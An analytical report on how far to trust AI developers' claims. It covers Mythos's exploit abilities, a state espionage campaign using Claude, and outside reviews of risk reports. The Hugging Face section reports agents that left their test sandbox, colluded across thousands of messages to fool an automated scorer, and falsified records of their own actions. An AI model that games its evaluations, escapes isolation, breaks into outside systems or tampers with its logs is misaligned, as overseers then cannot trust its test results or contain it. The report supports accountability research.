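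The scanner's accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct report. Of the 45 findings that curl received in November, 36 were ordinary bugs and five were vulnerabilities. The scanner was therefore right 91% of the time if any fault that needed fixing counts, but only 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but much too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

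Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger lists 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But the ledger has 2,736 entries, and most of the rest are waiting for a maintainer to act. The withdrawn findings are 9% of all entries, though more than half of the closed cases. Withdrawing a mistaken report is probably quicker than fixing a real flaw, so the closed cases may make Anthropic look worse than it will once the others are settled. The ledger therefore neither refutes nor confirms the claim.

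The doubts about severity don't overturn Anthropic's main claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities. If 90.6% of the 6,202 findings are real, and maintainers would accept the high or critical rating for 56% of those, roughly the proportion in Garrity's comparison, that leaves a little over 3,000.

Few of the well-known sceptics denied that Mythos could find flaws. Stenberg, for example, wrote that any project that had not yet used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with them, whether it used Mythos or a competitor. People accepted that Mythos could find flaws, so this isn't a case of a well-founded claim being rejected.

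### Is Mythos far better than earlier models?

The strongest evidence of a large improvement concerns exploits. In April, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to seize completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

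Mythos's three successes in ten attempts, against none in ten for the other model, could be due to chance. If two equally good models had three successes in 20 attempts between them, all three would be Mythos's about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all the attempts. A second test in May strengthened the result. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

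Sceptics criticise Anthropic's own Firefox test most. In that test, Mythos's success rate fell from 72% to 4.4% when two bugs were removed. The browser lacked some of its defences, and according to Anthropic's system card, the model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Critics were right that the 72% figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos could break into a browser that people actually use. But even under these easier conditions, and with the same two bugs available, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, compared with 181 for Mythos. Mythos also remained ahead of earlier models without the two bugs.

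Newport instead compared scores on CyberGym, a public test of whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos scored 83%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks that faulty questions cap the score at about 95% or less. If so, Mythos eliminated more than half of Opus 4.6's avoidable errors, and no model could have shown a much larger gain on this test.

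Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit development. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally capable, and Epoch AI attributed this partly to confusion between two versions of Mythos. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both companies' models exceeded the AI Security Institute's forecast, although the institute couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

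There is much less evidence that Mythos is far better at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 with the help of Mythos and only 22 with Opus 4.6, but it did not give both models the same budget and the same code. Epoch AI found a similar problem in the records of 21 large organisations. Serious vulnerabilities there were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the organisations were also putting far more resources into the search, partly because Anthropic was giving away a lot of free use.

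curl is useful here because other AI tools had already searched it. They had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before Stenberg received the Mythos report, so fewer flaws were left to find. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had, and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He also cautioned that he was judging the model on one project. Someone else ran the scan for him, so he could not try other ways of using it.

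Sceptics also cite AISLE's experiment, in which all eight small models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured. Because AISLE had shown them the faulty code, their task was much easier than finding the flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, one of them faulty, and a model always recognises the fault but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces. Searching the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms and one real flaw. AISLE argues that a good search system would narrow the code down first, as its own does, but this experiment did not test that step.

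Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in developing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thought Mythos's main advantages in finding them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Garrity's later figures cast doubt on its advantage in judging severity.

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on June 8 that people had come to believe Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which he said "is just not true." He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know the claim was false without those details. The reader was right, because curl and AISLE's experiment gave Schneier good reason to doubt the claim but not to deny it.

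The claim that Mythos was better at developing exploits is a better candidate for a well-founded claim that people rejected. A government body's tests supporting it were public by the end of April. Some critics had already dismissed the whole advance as hype, and Marcus and others continued to do so in June. But nobody has measured how many people disbelieved this specific claim, and several of the best-known critics were talking mainly about finding flaws.

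### Was it necessary to withhold the model?

Anthropic's argument for withholding Mythos depended more on the model's ability to exploit flaws than on the number it found. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say its ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks concerned them most. Software makers could not fix the vulnerabilities nearly as fast as Mythos found them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A public release in April would have given criminals the same model while most of these flaws were still unfixed.

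The danger was plausible, but its size was uncertain. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Sceptics add that GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe when OpenAI launched it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at developing exploits than the version of Mythos that Anthropic withheld.

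In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful version, Mythos 5, to selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with filters added. If a user asks for help with cybersecurity, Fable 5 refuses or passes the request to a weaker model. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the release as proof that Anthropic's earlier warning had been a performance: "Scare, hype, release." But a company that believed its warning would have released the model after building safeguards, as would one that wanted publicity, so the release is little evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

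The release does weaken one of Anthropic's arguments. Three months later, the ledger still listed only 202 vulnerabilities as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Most of the flaws that had made a public release seem dangerous in April were therefore probably still unfixed in June. If Fable 5 was safe to release, it was because the filters worked, rather than because programmers had used the extra time to repair the software.

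Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April. Even with a good estimate of the damage, people could disagree about whether preventing it justified denying everyone else a useful model. Withholding Mythos was a reasonable precaution, but Anthropic did not show that it was necessary, and people who doubted that it was necessary were not ignoring strong evidence.

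### Three other disputed claims

#### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others and write spam. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

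The people who doubted OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 were largely right, and the claim they rejected was not well supported. OpenAI had shown that the model could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but not that access to it would make deception much easier or more common. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing time, so anyone determined to misuse such a model could probably have obtained one.

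OpenAI's caution was still defensible, because the company could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. News stories that called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" also left out much of the company's uncertainty, but people remember the exaggerated version. Marcus points out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic, and he argues that they used the same publicity tactic for Mythos. This is a good reason to look hard at the evidence for the Mythos warning, but it doesn't show that the warning was false, since GPT-2 and Mythos had very different abilities and outsiders had tested Mythos within weeks.

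#### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

Several security researchers were sceptical, with some justification. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers. It also had to correct its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second. Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes invented results or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, which made it harder to believe that an almost fully automated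 campaign had gone well.

Anthropic also had something to lose by publishing, because it was admitting that spies had got past its safeguards and used its product to attack other organisations, although the story also advertised Claude's abilities. The admission is fairly good evidence that attackers misused Claude, but weaker evidence for the 80% to 90% figure, which outsiders could not check and which made the model look powerful.

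Later events have made the report more plausible. By April 2026, the AI Security Institute had found that Opus 4.6 could complete, on average, half the steps of the institute's simulated attack, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These events show that AI systems can carry out such attacks, but not that Claude did so for Chinese spies in 2025. The public never saw the evidence that would have justified confidence in Anthropic's account, so the people who doubted it lacked good reason to accept it.

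#### Waymo's crash data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes data on its crashes and must separately report many of them to federal regulators. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The study went through peer review, but its authors worked for Waymo. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo was reporting about 90% fewer serious crashes.

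In early 2025, a survey by the American Automobile Association found that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, while 13% said they would trust one. This could be read as people rejecting a well-founded claim, because Waymo's safety data were public and came from ordinary streets.

However, the survey shows only that the data had not reassured the public, not that people had considered Waymo's claim and disbelieved it. It asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and most respondents had probably never seen Waymo's data. Someone can also be afraid of flying even while believing that planes are safer than cars.

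Some of the fear was also justified. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise did not fully disclose the incident to regulators, and California suspended its permits. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because some had illegally passed stopped school buses. A low overall crash rate can hide a dangerous fault like this, particularly one that mostly endangers children.

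Waymo's data are also too limited to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 1.5 would be normal over 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a death. A person who says that driverless taxis have not yet been proved to save lives may therefore be right. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much stronger, and it contradicts the claim that Waymo's cars injure people as often as human drivers do.

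### Why people reject claims that have good support

Developers often withhold the evidence that would settle the matter, sometimes for good reasons. The usual practice in computer security is to keep a new vulnerability secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after someone fixes it. Anthropic would have had to follow this practice whether its claims about Mythos were accurate or exaggerated, so its secrecy was not evidence of exaggeration. But the secrecy left people with little evidence when they first formed their opinions. By the time Garrity could examine a substantial ledger, the debate was five months old, and the discrepancies he found gave sceptics more reason to doubt.

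Past exaggeration has a more lasting effect. GPT-2 is one example, but open-source maintainers had also seen false claims more recently. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, AI-written security bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop". They cost almost nothing to produce but took maintainers a lot of time to refute. Anyone who learned from experience to ignore such reports was right to do so then, but would have been wrong to ignore the ones from Mythos. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence, but an old record is a poor guide to a technology that has since changed greatly.

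A company's commercial motive is a much better reason to doubt some of its claims than others, but it makes people doubt all of them. Anthropic could not easily have invented Mozilla's 271 fixes or the AI Security Institute's results, but its claim that withholding Mythos was necessary had no comparable outside support. Critics such as AISLE and VulnCheck have commercial motives too, but their figures are still useful because readers can see how the critics got them.

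Companies make this worse when they announce several claims together. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 95% chance that Mythos finds serious flaws, a 60% chance that it is far better than earlier models, and a 40% chance that withholding it was necessary. If the claims are independent, there is only a 23% chance that all three are true. A reader who has to judge the announcement as a whole would call it hype, and so dismiss a claim she thinks is almost certainly true. Judging the claims together can also make people too trusting. The 271 fixes in Firefox are good evidence that Mythos finds flaws, but they don't show that earlier models would have missed them, and they are even weaker evidence of what criminals would have done with the model in April.

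## Which methods make trust more accurate?

The public might judge AI developers better if products that deserve seals carried them, speakers had to reveal what they stand to gain, speakers were asked to state their uncertainty honestly, or people were taught to be suspicious. Each of these methods can change what people believe, but it improves discernment only if it widens the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Many of the experiments can't show this because the participants never saw a false claim.

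### Seals and labels

The evidence is mixed on whether seals on AI products change trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 users and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and could ease some worries about privacy. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system, although trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

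If people trust a seal mostly because they already trust its issuer, the seal makes their trust more accurate only when the issuers they trust do good checks. Laypeople then have to judge the issuer, much as Goldman's novice has to judge an expert.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes similarly mixed results in earlier research. One explanation it discusses is that labels raise trust most for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect on very good or very bad ones. If that is right, putting the same seal on a mediocre system and an excellent one could make people worse at telling them apart. Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom had built or trained AI models, and showed them two labels resembling the energy ratings on household appliances. One called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says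 is true". The interviews could not show whether he would have noticed a false label, because both labels described real models.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. People who read about "trustworthy" AI did not judge the scenarios significantly differently from the other group, but they saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. A company could therefore benefit from using the word without making its cars any safer.

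All of these results concern what people say. The subtitle of *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) raises the possibility that a certificate could have no effect on how much people trust an automated financial adviser and still determine how they invest. A survey that measured only stated trust would miss the effect on investing.

Some evidence suggests that a wrong label can damage trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels meant to protect people from misleading images, and found that users' trust in the labels was fragile when images were mislabelled. OwnYourAI, a commercial site, summarises research in which an unreliable AI system lost more trust if it had been certified. This resembles Tenney's finding about witnesses who were confident and wrong. But people can lose trust in a bad label or certification only after someone exposes the mistake.

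### Disclosing a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised discounted the suggestion more heavily, but not enough to offset the increase, and their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because the advisers felt they had given fair warning.

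Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found another side effect in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). An adviser recommended the worse of two lotteries to participants and would gain if they chose it. Participants who learned about this interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because they felt that refusing would deny the adviser his reward or imply that he was biased. This pressure to comply was weaker if someone other than the adviser disclosed the interest, or if participants could decide in private or change their minds later.

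A person reading an AI company's announcement can ignore it without embarrassing anyone, so this pressure probably matters less for the public than for an official who regularly meets the company's staff. The public also learns little from disclosure, since people already know that AI developers profit from AI. In Kesselheim's study, physicians marked down good and bad company-funded trials by about the same amount, which suggests that even new information about funding may lower belief in claims regardless of their quality.

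Disclosure seems to work better when the speaker can avoid the conflict of interest. In three experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and advisers were more likely to refuse it if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This made the advisers more trustworthy without requiring the audience to become better judges. Disclosure would therefore probably help more with outside reviewers, who can turn down an AI developer's money, than with developers, who can't avoid a financial interest in their own products.

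### Stating uncertainty

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020) that stating uncertainty about a figure only slightly lowered people's trust in the figure and its source. This is relevant to companies that may fear people will stop believing them if they admit doubt. In the five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, a total of 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty when it was stated, but most of the fall in trust came when it was expressed in words, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range did little or no harm to trust.

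These experiments did not ask people to tell true figures from false ones, so they show only that speakers lose little trust by being honest about uncertainty. But stated probabilities could help an audience tell true claims from false ones if they differ from claim to claim. Suppose a developer makes 20 safety claims. It says it is 90% sure of ten of them, of which nine are true, and 50% sure of the other ten, of which five are true. An audience that knows only the overall record would believe every claim at 70% and get a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An audience that adopted the developer's own probabilities would score 0.17. If the developer said "we are confident" about all 20, the audience would have no way to improve on 0.21.

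This works only if the developer is well calibrated and honest. If a company puts 90% on every claim, its audience can't use the numbers to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

### Teaching people to be sceptical

In survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips, and news coverage about misinformation (*Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism*, 2024). All three reduced people's belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

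Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the claims people hear are true. As an invented example, suppose a warning lowers belief in true claims from 70% to 65% and belief in false claims from 40% to 30%. Discernment improves, because the gap between the two grows from 30 points to 35. If half of 100 claims are true, the average number of errors per person falls from 35 to 32.5. But if 90 are true, it rises from 31 to 34.5, because people reject more true claims and there are few false ones to catch. Nobody knows what proportion of AI developers' safety claims are true, and it probably differs between claims that reassure and claims that warn of danger.

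A warning can also change people's opinion of a speaker without changing the speaker's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without an explanation of its effects. The warning without an explanation reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that warning. But the warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. Because the chatbot tended to flatter people in every group, the experiment can't show whether the same warning would also have reduced trust in a good adviser.

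These methods assume that the public has to get better at judging whom to trust. Experts and officials can examine the evidence behind a particular claim, which the public can't do.

### Outside review of a specific claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. That benefits the organisations, but it helps people judge which claims to trust only if reviewers treat strong and weak claims differently. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, and published its disagreements as well as its conclusions.

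METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concern sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is about whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

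| Review | Where METR agreed | Where METR disagreed or was unsure | What METR could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low | The models might pursue bad aims without writing them down, or behave well because they recognise a test | Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models; most employees' accounts, since METR interviewed only one |
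| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk is very low but not negligible | METR was uncertain whether the model was unable to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests | How Anthropic had questioned employees who gave worrying answers in a survey |
| May 2026, on automated research by Opus 4.6 | The risk is very low | Anthropic's evidence was not good enough to establish this | The full follow-up conversations with those employees, which METR saw only in summary |

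The first review corrected a mistake that a reader could not have found. Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can make the written reasoning misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three during the review, partly because Anthropic addressed some of them.

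The later reviews show how a reassuring summary can hide weaker evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up only with these five, and METR thought this could have pushed them towards safer answers. METR (2026) then found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

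METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science. METR said it would likely have disagreed without that outside evidence. Its agreement, which is all a seal would show, should make readers more confident that the model is safe in this respect, but the full review should also make them less confident in how Anthropic supports its claims.

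Part of METR's evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, which is a serious limitation. Months without a disaster can reassure customers who use the model now, but that evidence could not have helped anyone decide whether Anthropic should release it in February.

A review also covers only what the reviewer examined. METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised one of its earlier ratings in that area in August after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. METR might have missed the gap too, but anyone who took its agreement as approval of the full report would have been trusting sections it had not reviewed.

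Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews but didn't. The only change it obtained was the rewording of one minor point that revealed too much about how it trains models. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication.

### Reporting results in a standard form

An official who lacks the time to question a company for weeks, as METR did, depends on what the company chooses to report. A standard form could have prevented the confusion over Anthropic's survey by requiring the company to give the number of people asked, the exact question, every available answer, and any answers that changed afterwards. Anthropic would then have reported that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

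*STREAM* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, proposes such a standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It lists what developers should disclose about what they tested, how they tested it, and how the results affected their decisions, and includes a three-page template. Readers can use it to notice what a company has left out, which is much harder in a hundred-page system card with no fixed order.

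The most valuable line on such a form might be one where the company must state, before it runs the test, what result would change its mind. Otherwise, the company can explain away almost any result after seeing it. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave to suggest that it had dangerous goals.

Medicine offers some evidence that trust becomes more accurate when researchers register in advance the main outcome they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Researchers began registering their main outcomes around 2000, and only 2 of the next 25 trials (8%) found a benefit. Other things changed in those years, including the standard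 of ordinary treatment that new drugs had to beat, but a fall that large suggests that researchers had previously been choosing outcomes that made their treatments look good. A doctor who trusted every trial would have been wrong less often after the change, even without getting better at judging trials.

Standard forms can't stop a company from lying, and companies could learn to fill them in with weak tests they expect to pass. The forms mainly help honest companies show that their claims are stronger than their competitors'.

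### Scoring developers' predictions

METR has also asked Anthropic to predict how its models will perform. In its 2026 review of sabotage risk, METR found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could do. If developers published such predictions with probabilities, others could score them, which would gradually give outsiders the track records they now lack.

The predictions would have to be worded much more exactly than those in Anthropic's survey. The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box. If the event never happened, the first person would deserve a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, and the second would deserve 0.24, about the same as the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to everything.

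Scores are also unreliable when they are based on few predictions. Suppose a developer says it is 90% sure of each of its claims, but only 70% of them come true in the long run. With ten predictions, it still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right and looking well calibrated. With 50, its chance of getting at least 45 right is less than one in a thousand. These figures assume the predictions are independent, which they often won't be, since one wrong assumption about how fast models improve could make many forecasts wrong at once.

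A company could also protect its score by predicting only things that are nearly certain. To prevent this, an outside body could choose the questions, ask every developer the same ones, and compare the answers with those of independent forecasters. The scores would be most useful for claims about abilities, release dates and test results, and much less useful for warnings, which are hard to check afterwards. A good score on release dates would also be weak evidence that the company's safeguards work.

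### What outsiders established about the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was a harder test of outside review than Anthropic's risk reports had been. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and attributed it to AI agents, but did not know which model powered them. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

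On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models for the analysis.

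| OpenAI's account | What the outside investigators found |
|---|---|
| An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part | Confirmed: about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The agents were trying to solve their test tasks | Corrected in part: they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it |
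| OpenAI never intended to release the research model | Not checked: they had only OpenAI's statement, and could not run the model themselves |
| The agents obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face | Outside the scope of the investigation |
| OpenAI's new security measures will help prevent a repeat | Outside the scope of the investigation |

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The investigators found that many agents already believed their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how to make a failed task look like a success. This correction about motive is important because an agent that steals an answer cheats on only one test, while agents that study how to deceive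 the scorer give people a reason to doubt test results in general, including those that companies cite when they say a model is safe.

At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators read were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones.

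More access made the investigation more accurate. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators at first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the week of the attack. They revised their report heavily after the extra visits.

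The investigators stated their remaining doubts. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, though the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was describing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

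METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it came out, so it would be wrong to say that they verified OpenAI's account of the breach. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding, but readers can't tell from OpenAI's description alone which findings CrowdStrike tested or whether it disagreed with any.

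According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that independent investigators trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR said this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with OpenAI covered neither task, so outsiders now know a good deal about what the agents did and why, but little about whether something similar is likely to happen again.

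OpenAI and others revised their statements as they learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that some other incidents were separate. He argues that silent changes would be a failure of public reporting, but that dated corrections like these are not, because they preserve what an organisation knew and when. Dated corrections also let readers score a company's first statements against its later ones.

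The belief that the tests were isolated was wrong. OpenAI describes its evaluations as running in an "isolated environment", but states in the same report that agents in training runs had reached the internet by May 26, about six weeks before the attack began. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at around the same time. On June 27, staff investigating an alert decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July they found a serious compromise, made repairs, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

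The outside investigators did not establish any of this, because their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence comes from OpenAI, so on the question of isolation, outsiders are relying on a believable admission against the company's own interest rather than an independent check.

"Isolated" described how OpenAI had designed the tests, but people could easily think it described how the tests were actually running. A standard report could have separated the two by including when someone last tried to get out of the test environment and whether they succeeded. The incident surprised even specialists. One of the three investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which describes it as a major warning that might be the last.
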